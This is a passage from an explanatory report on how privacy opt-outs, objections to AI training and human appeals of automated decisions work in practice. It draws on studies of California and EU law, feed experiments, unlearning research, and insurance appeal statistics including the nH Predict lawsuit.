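California's revised privacy law took effect in January 2023. Charatan and his co-author Eleanor Birrell visited 25,000 popular websites every month from November 2022 to November 2023 to see how the sites' opt-outs changed. The number of sites that recorded a browser's refusal rose from 235 to 814. Most of that increase came by January, with no visible jump in July, when enforcement began.

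Other changes made it harder to opt out. The revised law let companies remove the opt-out link from their homepage if they honoured browser signals. The number of sites that accepted only the signal rose from 23 to 340, at a time when most popular browsers didn't support it. Of the 2,429 sites that had a link at the start, about 24% offered no opt-out at all by the end. Charatan and Birrell attribute this to the law's narrower scope, since it now covered companies handling the data of 100,000 people instead of 50,000. Some of these sites may have stopped selling data, which the researchers couldn't observe.

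Many companies that the law covered offered no opt-out link. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, found one on 70% of 496 websites that were probably subject to the law in July 2023. Fewer than 30% of the websites without one said that they didn't sell personal data.

### Devices, profiles and inferences

Even a company that records a refusal may apply it too narrowly. In 2020, opting out with the advertising company Outbrain covered only one device, and people had to do it again after clearing their cookies. To cover all of a person's devices, a company has to know which ones are theirs, and that may require the kind of tracking the person wants to stop.

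A company that stops selling someone's data can still keep and use it. California's ordinary right to deletion covers only data collected from the person, not what a company has inferred about her. The state's new platform, which lets people use a single request to have data brokers delete their data, does cover inferences.

In 2024 it emerged that General Motors had sold customers' driving data, without their consent, to two brokers that used it to create risk scores for car insurers. Many customers then faced higher premiums or couldn't get insurance. If a driver had opted out after the sale, General Motors would have had to stop selling her data, but her request wouldn't by itself have erased the brokers' scores or made an insurer reconsider her premium.

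### Why people usually can't check

Misuse of an email address is fairly easy to detect. The researchers who invented two people created email accounts for them and used the accounts only for the study, so when marketing emails arrived, they could tell that brokers had misused the addresses. A driver has no such evidence of whether a company still uses her driving data to score her, because she sees only her premium, which can rise for many reasons. To find out, she would need the score, the data behind it and an estimate of what the score would have been without her driving data.

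She could ask the company what data it has about her, but it might not answer. In the 2025 study, a researcher requested her own data from 454 registered brokers, and 43% never responded. A person who does get a reply usually can't check whether it is true. Of the 322 brokers that received a deletion request in an invented person's name, 70% never reported the result, though some may have considered their form's confirmation page an answer. Another 2.5% gave a wrong answer, such as claiming to have deleted data that never existed.

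Requests from invented people can't show whether brokers honour real requests, because brokers hold no data about invented people to delete or stop selling. Van Kempen and colleagues suggest that real people could make requests and later ask for their data to check whether the company had complied. That would test deletion better, but it wouldn't show whether a broker was still selling data it had lawfully kept.

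Clearer notices would help a little, though even people who understand a notice have to trust the company that wrote it. California's regulations now require companies to give people a way to confirm that an opt-out has gone through, whereas the 2023 version said only that websites "may" display whether they had processed a browser's signal. Charatan and Birrell tested such notices on 775 Californians who visited an imitation furniture shop. Some notices stated that the shop had ignored the visitor's opt-out signal. When this notice appeared in a banner in the middle of the page, 38% of visitors understood that the shop sold their data, compared with 17.6% when it appeared as text at the bottom.

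Californian job applicants who opt out of automated decisions from January 2027 will face a similar problem. If an employer accepts an applicant's opt-out but a recruiter looks at her score anyway and rejects her, she will probably get the same email as if the recruiter had read only her résumé.

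## What refusing changes in how a person is treated

A person who opts out may still get the same score, price or feed, even if the company finds the right records, stops using them and notifies everyone it sold them to. This is because automated systems learn mostly from other people's data.

### Why the model barely changes

A model that predicts job performance or loan defaults estimates patterns from many people's records, such as how often people with a certain work history stay in a job for more than a year. Any such estimate is partly a matter of chance. Statisticians measure the chance variation as the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If a share p of people refuse, the standard error is larger by a factor of

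1/√(1 − p)

| Share refusing | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5.62% (England's health data opt-out) | 2.9% |
| 9.9% (Australia's My Health Record) | 5.4% |
| 50% | 41% |

Even a 41% increase in the standard error may not matter when a company has many records. With a million records, it can estimate a proportion close to 50% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. If half of those people refuse, the standard error rises to 0.07 points, a change too small for a lender to notice.

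Large language models seem to be even less sensitive to losing data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that when data is the limiting factor, a language model's prediction error is roughly proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.095. By that rule, losing half the data raises the error by about 7%, and losing 1% raises it by about 0.1%.

The square-root formula assumes that people refuse at random and that each record is independent of the others, but refusals are rarely random. Suppose half of all applicants who once took a long career break go on to do well in a job. If 30% of those who do well refuse the use of their records, but only 10% of the rest do, then 44% of the people whose records remain did well. A model trained on those records will underrate people with career breaks by about six percentage points, so the refusals disadvantage people like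 those who refused. If the less successful applicants had refused more often than the successful ones, the model would have overrated the group.

Refusals also matter more in small groups. With records from 400 people in a rare occupation, the standard error of a proportion near 50% is 2.5 percentage points. If 300 of them refuse, it doubles to 5. A group that deliberately withheld its data could use this loss of precision to bargain for better terms, but in the meantime its other members would get less reliable scores.

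### What other people's data reveal

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, computer scientists who study the mathematics of privacy, give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may raise his premium after reading the study. He would pay the same premium whether he had taken part in the study or refused.

One person's data can affect what a company can infer about others, which economists call a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this mathematically. In the model, a platform wants to estimate a characteristic of each user, and each user's data show that characteristic with some random error. The model measures what the platform learns about a user by how much her data or other people's reduce the mean squared error of its estimate (the average squared gap between the estimate and the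 truth).

Suppose a platform's initial error about each of two users, Ana and Bea, is 1, and the random error in each user's data also has a variance of 1. If only Bea shares her data, the platform's error about her falls by 0.5. If only Ana shares, the error about Bea still falls by ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between their characteristics. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by 0.32, nearly two-thirds as much as if Bea had shared her own data.

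Few pairs of people are that similar, but platforms have many users. If n other people share their data and every pair of people has the same correlation ρ, the model's general formula gives a reduction of nρ²/(2 + (n − 1)ρ) for someone who refuses. The table uses a correlation of only 0.3.

| Other people who share | Error reduction if she refuses | Error reduction if she shares too |
|---|---|---|
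| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The platform learns almost nothing about her from one other person's data, but a thousand people's data gives it about half of what it would know if she shared hers too. If 500 of that thousand also refused, the figure would still round to 0.30.

The calculation depends on the platform knowing whom she resembles, which requires some information about her, such as a job title, a postcode or a list of friends. If her refusal covered those details too, the company would have little more than the population average to use. Such a refusal is possible in advertising but hardly in recruitment, because an employer has to see some kind of application.

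The model may also explain why people sell their data for so little. In a simpler version, without random error, Ana and Bea are nearly identical and Ana sells her data. The platform then knows almost everything about Bea, so she has little left to protect and would accept a price close to zero for her own data. Once Bea sells, the same is true of Ana. The platform can therefore buy both sets of data for almost nothing, even if Bea values her privacy highly.

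This is another reason to doubt that low opt-out rates mean people don't mind. Someone may care a lot about her privacy and correctly judge that refusing would protect little of it. But Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that sharing data produces a net gain if nobody values privacy more than the platform values the information. Losses arise when people who care a great deal about privacy resemble people who care little, or resemble each other.

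Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call the same problem the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who consent make the choice for everyone else. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Its analysts identified distinctive patterns in the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby shower registry, a tiny proportion of its customers, and looked for the same patterns in other customers' records.

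Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's refusal matters less as the people who consent come to resemble a representative sample. They still see a role for consent, but say that privacy protection should never have depended on it alone.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations among people who share some feature. In one of her examples, a photo of one man's tattoo helps the authorities identify another man as a gang member. Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about other people, whereas the word "externality" makes this sound like a side effect. An opt-out gives the first man some control over his relation with the company, but it gives the second man none.

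Horizontal relations can also help people. If a doctor diagnoses a patient's rare disease from patterns in other patients' records, the patient benefits from data she never supplied, and she would benefit even if she had withheld her own. An inference that can still be made after someone refuses is therefore a problem only when it is unwelcome, unfair or wrong, and an opt-out can't separate those inferences from the helpful ones.

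### When the refusal is itself a clue

A company can also use a refusal as evidence about the person who refused. Suppose that 10% of borrowers are at high risk of default, and that 4% of high-risk borrowers and 2% of low-risk borrowers refuse the use of their data. Of 10,000 borrowers, 40 high-risk and 180 low-risk people refuse. A lender who knows only that someone refused should estimate the chance that the person is high-risk at 40 in 220, or about 18%, nearly twice the 10% rate among all borrowers. For borrowers who didn't refuse, the estimate falls only to 9.8%.

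Most of the people who refused are low-risk, but the lender still has a statistical reason to treat them all with suspicion, because high-risk borrowers refuse more often than low-risk ones. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates. If both groups refused equally often, a refusal would not help the lender judge a borrower's risk.

The default also matters, because under an opt-in rule most people who haven't agreed have probably just done nothing. If 60% of high-risk and 50% of low-risk borrowers don't agree, the estimated risk for someone who hasn't agreed is about 12%, so she stands out much less than someone who has actively opted out.

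A lender can penalize refusal without intending to. Many models accept missing data as an input, and a model trained on past borrowers will learn that people with a blank field default more often. To prevent this, the lender has to hide the refusal from the model, for instance by filling the blank with an average value. Hiding a refusal from a recruiter is harder, because she can see that an application has no score.

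In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the law professor Scott Peppet described how this pressure can build. An insurer might have five drivers whose claims will cost it €200, €400, €600, €800 and €1,000 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, €600. It then offers a lower price to anyone who installs a tracker and proves to be a safe driver.

The two safest drivers accept a tracker. The other three cost an average of €800, so the insurer raises their price to that amount, and the €600 driver now saves money by accepting a tracker too. The remaining two cost an average of €900, so the price rises again and the €800 driver accepts. The last driver has kept her privacy, but the insurer now knows exactly what she will cost and charges her €1,000, even though all five drivers had a right to refuse throughout.

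Unravelling goes that far only if disclosure is cheap and verifiable and people have no reason to refuse except having something to hide. But drivers may dislike being tracked, distrust the device or never read the offer. Each careful driver who refuses for such reasons makes refusal a weaker sign of risky driving, which makes it safer for others to refuse.

Law can also limit the pressure. According to *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023), the GDPR doesn't let firms discriminate against people who decline to share data, while California's law lets them offer explicit incentives for sharing. A rule against penalizing refusal is easier to enforce for posted prices than in hiring, where employers don't have to explain why they preferred someone else.

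### What happened when Europeans refused tracking

Most of these arguments rest on theory and arithmetic. Aridor and colleagues tested some of them with data from an advertising intermediary that works with many of the largest online travel agencies. When someone searches for a flight, the intermediary predicts whether she will buy from the site she is on. If she seems unlikely to buy there, it shows her ads from competing sites. People in the EU who refuse its cookies disappear from its data and don't see its ads.

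The researchers compared European countries with countries outside the GDPR from April to July 2018, around the regulation's compliance date. The number of cookies the intermediary observed in the European countries fell by about 12.5% relative to the other countries. The share of the remaining identifiers that it saw again over time, which the researchers call trackability, rose by 8%.

Trackability rose largely because of how people had protected their privacy before the GDPR. Someone who deletes her cookies or browses in private mode still sends data, but she looks like a new person on each visit. These short, false histories had confused the intermediary. After the GDPR took effect, some of these people seem to have refused cookies instead, which removed their data altogether and left fewer false histories in the rest. People who rarely visit a site may also have been less willing to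 consent, which would have raised trackability too.

The change made the remaining customers more valuable to advertisers. Suppose five people click on an ad and three buy a ticket, but one buyer has deleted her cookies, so the advertiser can't connect her purchase with her click. The advertiser records two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If she refuses tracking and never sees the ad, the advertiser records two sales from four clicks, or 50%. Advertisers gradually raised their average bids by about 12%.

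Clicks fell by 13.5%, so the intermediary lost business. Its revenue probably fell too, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Its predictions did not get worse. On the measure the company uses for how well the system separates buyers from non-buyers, they improved slightly, though the change was not statistically significant.

Losing about an eighth of its cookies therefore had no measurable effect on the model, as expected from the sampling formula. It may also have exposed the people who stayed. Aridor and colleagues note that people who withheld their data made others easier to track, the reverse of the usual data externality. Whether this harms the people who stayed depends on how companies use the data, since they could benefit from more relevant ads but lose out from personalised prices.

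The study covers one company in one industry over about three months, when many websites didn't fully comply. It also counts cookies rather than people, so someone who often deletes her cookies appears many times. Still, few other studies measure what a prediction system did after a large number of people withdrew at once.

### Feeds without profiling

The effect of refusing is easier to see in social media feeds, because a platform can replace a personalised feed straight away. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each of their recommendation systems that doesn't use profiling. The company chooses the alternative, which could show the newest posts first or the most popular posts in the country. The right covers only how content is selected, so the platform may keep collecting data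 about what the person reads.

A choice of feed also has to last. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. Meta said it would appeal.

The best evidence on the effects of a different feed comes from the United States. In late 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and more than 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months around the presidential election, a random half of each group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks by what it predicts they will respond to.

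People on the new feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, and they liked and commented on fewer posts. On Facebook, the share of political content they saw rose by about 15% and the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. They also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. A ranking algorithm also filters content, so people who left it lost some of that filtering along with the personalisation.

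In results published in 2023, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' political polarisation, political knowledge or most of the other attitudes they measured.

That finding has limits. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had changed its ranking algorithm during the experiment, as an emergency measure to reduce misinformation around the election. The ranked feed may therefore have contained fewer untrustworthy sources than normal. The experiment also switched individual users while nearly everyone else kept the ranked feed. Politicians and publishers still wrote posts that the algorithm would rank highly, and the participants still read them. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a whole country switched, and we are unlikely to find out from a right that each person uses separately.

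Refusing a personalised feed after using it may also achieve less than never having had one. In an experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

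### Objecting to AI training

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU, and on their conversations with its chatbot. Its legal basis was legitimate interests, so people had a right to object. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. Users did not have to give a reason, and Meta promised to honour every objection.

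Training began on May 27. Users who objected before then kept their posts out of it, while later objections applied only to future training. No objection covered public posts or photos in which someone else had shared information about the user.

A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on May 23, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The opt-out therefore helped justify using data from everyone who did neither.

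An objection made after training doesn't change the model. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, each of which reflects many documents, so engineers can't find and remove one person's posts. They have three main alternatives.

- They can retrain the model without the person's data. This certainly works, but it can cost as much as the original training.
- They can divide the data into parts beforehand, train a separate model on each and combine the results. They then have to retrain only the part that held her data. Bourtoule and colleagues, who proposed this in 2021, showed that it saves time, but it can reduce accuracy and has to be in place from the start.
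- They can adjust the finished model so that it no longer reproduces certain material. This is much cheaper but less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the third approach in 2024. On average, the adjusted models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the models' numbers with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, which showed that most of the knowledge had still been there.

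Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that opting out is ineffective for musicians and artists once a model has learned from their work. They add that the problem grows when developers train new models on text or images that an older model produced, because nobody can then trace whose work contributed. Personal posts probably raise the same difficulty. The researchers also object that opting out forces people to choose between accepting every future use of the model and giving up any benefit from taking part.

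EU law may soon include a right to object to AI training. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included a new article, 88c, that would let companies develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports the change, notes that the Commission paired the article with an "unconditional right to object".

In April 2026, the member states' draft explicitly opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position they agreed on October 21 includes a version of it, now numbered 88bis. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that its reference to the right to object was added only in the last compromise text, after several countries had pressed for it. Spain had wanted companies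 to justify any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a rule for a single technology.

The Council's wording appears to give people less than the Commission's did, because it refers to the existing Article 21, under which the right to object is conditional. Meta's 2025 form was more generous. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text as applying the right to object to any processing for AI, whatever the company's legal ground, which would extend Article 21 beyond the two grounds it now covers.

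noyb's *AI* (2026), a critique from the Austrian privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, maintains that the reference adds nothing, since Article 21 would apply without it. For training on the basis of legitimate interest, the most likely case, this is correct. noyb also points out that the rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and things they wrote online decades ago. Meta could notify its own users. A person whose old forum posts are in another company's training data would first have to find out which company to write to.

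The Council's text is stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. Cornelißen explains that it permits such data only when they are present incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. The second option takes into account the weakness of removal methods, and it would protect a person from exposure even though the model had learned from her data.

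None of this is law yet, and Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The EU's data protection authorities said in their February 2026 opinion that the new article was unnecessary. If lawmakers keep it, the authorities want them to clarify the right to object, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

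### Where refusing does protect the person

Refusing works best against treatment that requires the person's own data. For example, the intermediary could no longer follow the travellers who refused cookies or show them its ads. Aridor and colleagues call such people "clear winners" of privacy law. The prediction model remained as accurate as before, but the intermediary no longer applied it to these travellers.

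Refusing also works when the harm comes from a specific fact about a person. A woman hiding from a violent former partner needs a data broker to stop selling her new address, and other people's records are unlikely to reveal it. If a General Motors driver had been able to refuse before the company sold her driving data, the brokers could not have built a risk score from how hard she braked. Her insurer would still have had her age, address and past claims, and would have set her premium as it did for other drivers with the same details.

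Objecting to AI training before it happens can help in a similar way. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages came from a single document. Leaving out one document has no visible effect on what a model can do, but it prevents the model from reproducing a phone number in that document, unless the number also appears elsewhere in the training data.

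In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a person's refusal withholds less information the more other people's data already reveal about her. If their data have reduced the platform's error about her by L, where the initial error is 1, her own data reduce it by a further (1 − L)²/(2 − L). Her refusal therefore prevents a reduction of 0.5 when others' data reveal nothing about her, but less than 0.01 when they have already removed 90% of the error.

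By this measure, only some of the data in dispute in the Eightfold case would be worth refusing. Kistler's 19 years in product management resemble the careers of many other people in the system, so a model can predict a lot about her from the first lines of her résumé. The places she visits each week are much harder to guess from other people's records. If the company uses location data, as she alleges, a refusal covering that data would keep employers from getting information they could not easily get any other way.

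## Asking for a human decision instead

Someone who wants to refuse a score has to do so before she knows whether it would help or hurt her. An appeal comes after the decision, when a person the system rejected knows the result and has a strong reason to act, and the people it accepted don't have to do anything. Lawmakers increasingly prefer appeals. California lets businesses offer a human appeal in place of its opt-out, and Colorado's SB 26-189 provides only for a review after the decision.

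Appeals also suit operators, who can score everyone the same way and pay people to look only at disputed results. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and a recruiter needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 1,670 hours. If the employer rejects 9,500 people and 5% of them appeal, the reviews take about 79 hours. If 5% of applicants opted out instead, reading their applications would take about as long, but the employer would have to compare scored applicants with unscored ones.

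The main disadvantage of an appeal is that the harm has already begun. By the time a reviewer reads a rejected application, the employer may have filled the job. An appeal also depends on people noticing that something went wrong, which is easy when a loan is refused and much harder when the interest rate is slightly worse.

### What a real review requires

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result, and her employer must not punish her for using it. She needs the score, the evidence behind it, and enough time to read that evidence. She also has to reach her own view instead of looking for reasons to confirm the score.

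The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) turns much of this into a legal standard. It bars the reviewer from simply deferring to the machine and requires them to have training and enough information to understand the tool's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. But the definition sets no minimum time for a review. Deference is also hard to prove, because a reviewer who agrees with the machine after careful thought leaves the same record as one who agrees without thinking.

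Time is often the easiest of these conditions to check. Plaintiffs suing the American insurer Cigna allege that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). If that is true, the doctors had full authority to approve the claims but can't have read them.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether humans had really been involved in decisions about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, in cases the drivers had brought. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. It said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the team had or that anyone had spoken to the drivers. It concluded that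 the team's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. The court also found automated decisions elsewhere in the two companies' systems, including how Uber matched drivers with rides and the fraud scores Ola gave its drivers.

The rulings matter because the court made Uber prove that its reviewers had a real part in the decisions. Drivers could not have proved the opposite, since they had no access to the review team or its files. But it took a union-backed lawsuit and two rounds in court, and winning mainly entitled the drivers to an explanation. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't explained the decisions properly.

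### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that even sincere reviewers can do what these laws expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that requiring them to try can make things worse, because it gives an agency an excuse to adopt a faulty system and lets it blame the employee assigned to watch the system when it fails. Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

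Later experiments strongly support his first claim. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported one in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions using an AI system's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, people chose candidates from different groups at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants had the authority to ignore the recommendations but apparently used little independent judgment.

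Human reviewers who overrule an algorithm may make the decision worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, partly because they made good use of information the algorithm didn't have.

Information also seems to explain one of the more encouraging results. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could see other records about the family and had heard what the caller said.

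Most of this research concerns people who see the machine's advice while making a first decision. Someone reviewing an appeal also knows that the person affected disputes the decision, and may have new evidence from them. That should make reviewers less likely to defer to the machine, though they may feel pressure to defend their employer's original decision.

Operators could reduce deference to the score by hiding it until reviewers have written down their own views. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people decide first, or wait for the AI's advice, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people liked these designs least, and an employer that wants quick reviews has little reason to choose them.

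### How many people appeal and how many win

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, because the government requires many insurers to report them. The figures cover all denials, whether a person or software made them, so they measure how appeals work and not how accurate AI is.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for Americans who qualify for Medicare, mostly people aged 65 and over. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned the denial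 in 80.7% of those appeals.

People with individual plans from the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appeal far less often. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network care. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Only 4% of the people who lost then appealed to an independent reviewer. Many may not have known they could, since just 40% of consumers in a 2023 KFF survey believed they had a legal right to an outside appeal.

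These two appeal rates aren't directly comparable. The marketplace figures concern bills for care patients have already received, and many of the denials are for duplicate claims or missing information. In Medicare Advantage, the patient is still waiting for treatment and often has a doctor who wants to provide it. A rejected job applicant has no equivalent of that doctor, so the marketplace rate may be the better guide to how often applicants would appeal.

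The newest figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which compiles the 2025 prior authorisation results that the largest insurers had to publish. The insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace. The 67% doesn't show that the rate fell from 80.7%, because it covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests.

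Social media platforms receive many more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest moderation decisions and doesn't allow software alone to decide these complaints. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million decisions in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

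Contesting a deleted post may take only a few taps, which helps explain why there are so many appeals. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year in the EU, so even 165 million appeals cover a small percentage of them.

### The errors nobody appeals

Patients who appeal Medicare Advantage denials aren't a random sample, so the outcomes of their appeals don't show that about 80% of all denials are wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and so are patients with energy, money or a persistent doctor.

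The table shows two invented insurers that each deny 1,000 requests. Both receive 115 appeals and reverse 93 of those denials (81%), figures very close to the real ones. In this example, every appeal reaches the right result.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 150 | 850 |
| Wrong denials appealed and reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Wrong denials nobody appealed | 57 | 757 |

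At insurer A, 62% of wrongly denied patients appeal, and only 6% of the unappealed denials are wrong. At insurer B, those figures are 11% and 86%, yet nobody could tell the two insurers apart by looking at their appeal statistics.

By the same reasoning, the number of uncorrected errors is lowest if every unappealed denial was correct and highest if every one was wrong.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | HealthCare.gov, 2024 |
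|---|---|---|
| Denials | 4.1 million | 85 million |
| Reversed on appeal | About 380,000 | About 90,000 |
| Not appealed | 3.6 million | 84.7 million |
| Errors among these, at least | 0 | 0 |
| Errors if they were wrong as often as appealed denials | 2.9 million | 29 million |
| Errors, at most | 3.6 million | 84.7 million |

If people who appeal have stronger cases on average than people who don't, the middle figure becomes the maximum. This assumption sounds reasonable, but it could be wrong if the sickest patients have both the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal. For HealthCare.gov, the limits are so wide that they are almost useless, since 99.7% of denials were never appealed.

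Checking a random sample of denials, appealed or not, would narrow these limits. The US health department's inspector general did this for 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2024, about 530,000 denials would have been wrong. About 150,000 of those would remain uncorrected if every successful appeal reversed a wrong denial, but all 530,000 might remain if appeals succeeded only because patients supplied missing documents.

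That range is rough because the sample was small and several years old. It is still far more informative than the appeals alone, and its top end is less than a fifth of the 2.9 million in the table.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known American lawsuit over algorithm-assisted denials involves this statistical problem. In spring 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

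His estate and other plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a model owned by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) says the model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million patients to predict how long the patient should need care. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined those who didn't. They also allege that when patients and doctors asked for the model's reports, employees refused because the information was proprietary.

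If the plaintiffs can prove this, the human reviewers lacked both authority and independence, whatever their job titles. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. According to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and isn't used for coverage decisions.

The complaint's most quoted numbers are weaker than its account of how staff worked. It states that the model has a 90% error rate, but infers this from the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. It also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from KFF's 2021 data on marketplace plans. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate for prior authorisation in 2024 was nearly 60 times as high. Barrows and Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another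 insurer that used nH Predict, repeats the 0.2% figure.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided who is right. A judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how managers evaluated the staff who used it, but let it withhold the source code and underlying data. The two sides were still arguing over pre-trial motions in August.

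### Whether rare appeals change the operator's behaviour

Defenders of appeals reply that appeals can protect even people who never file one. A reversal costs the operator money and creates a record, so a sensible operator will try to avoid mistakes.

Whether the cost is high enough depends on how many wrong decisions people challenge. Suppose a wrong denial saves an insurer $1,000 if nobody appeals. If the patient appeals and wins, the insurer pays the $1,000 it owed anyway, plus $200 to handle the appeal. If patients get 10% of wrong denials reversed, the insurer gains an average of $880 per wrong denial (0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $200). Wrong denials would become unprofitable only if each reversal cost the insurer more than $9,000 instead of $200. If patients got 60% reversed, about $670 would be enough.

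An operator can also make a reversal less useful to the person who wins it. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that after patients won their appeals, UnitedHealth immediately asked for updated medical records so it could start the process again.

The Medicare Advantage figures show little sign that insurers learn from reversals. An insurer that did should gradually stop issuing denials it expects to overturn. Patients appealed a growing share of denials, from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in each of those years. Insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. However, some reversals happen because the first request lacked documents, which the insurer can't fully control. Nobody knows how many requests insurers would deny if patients couldn't appeal.

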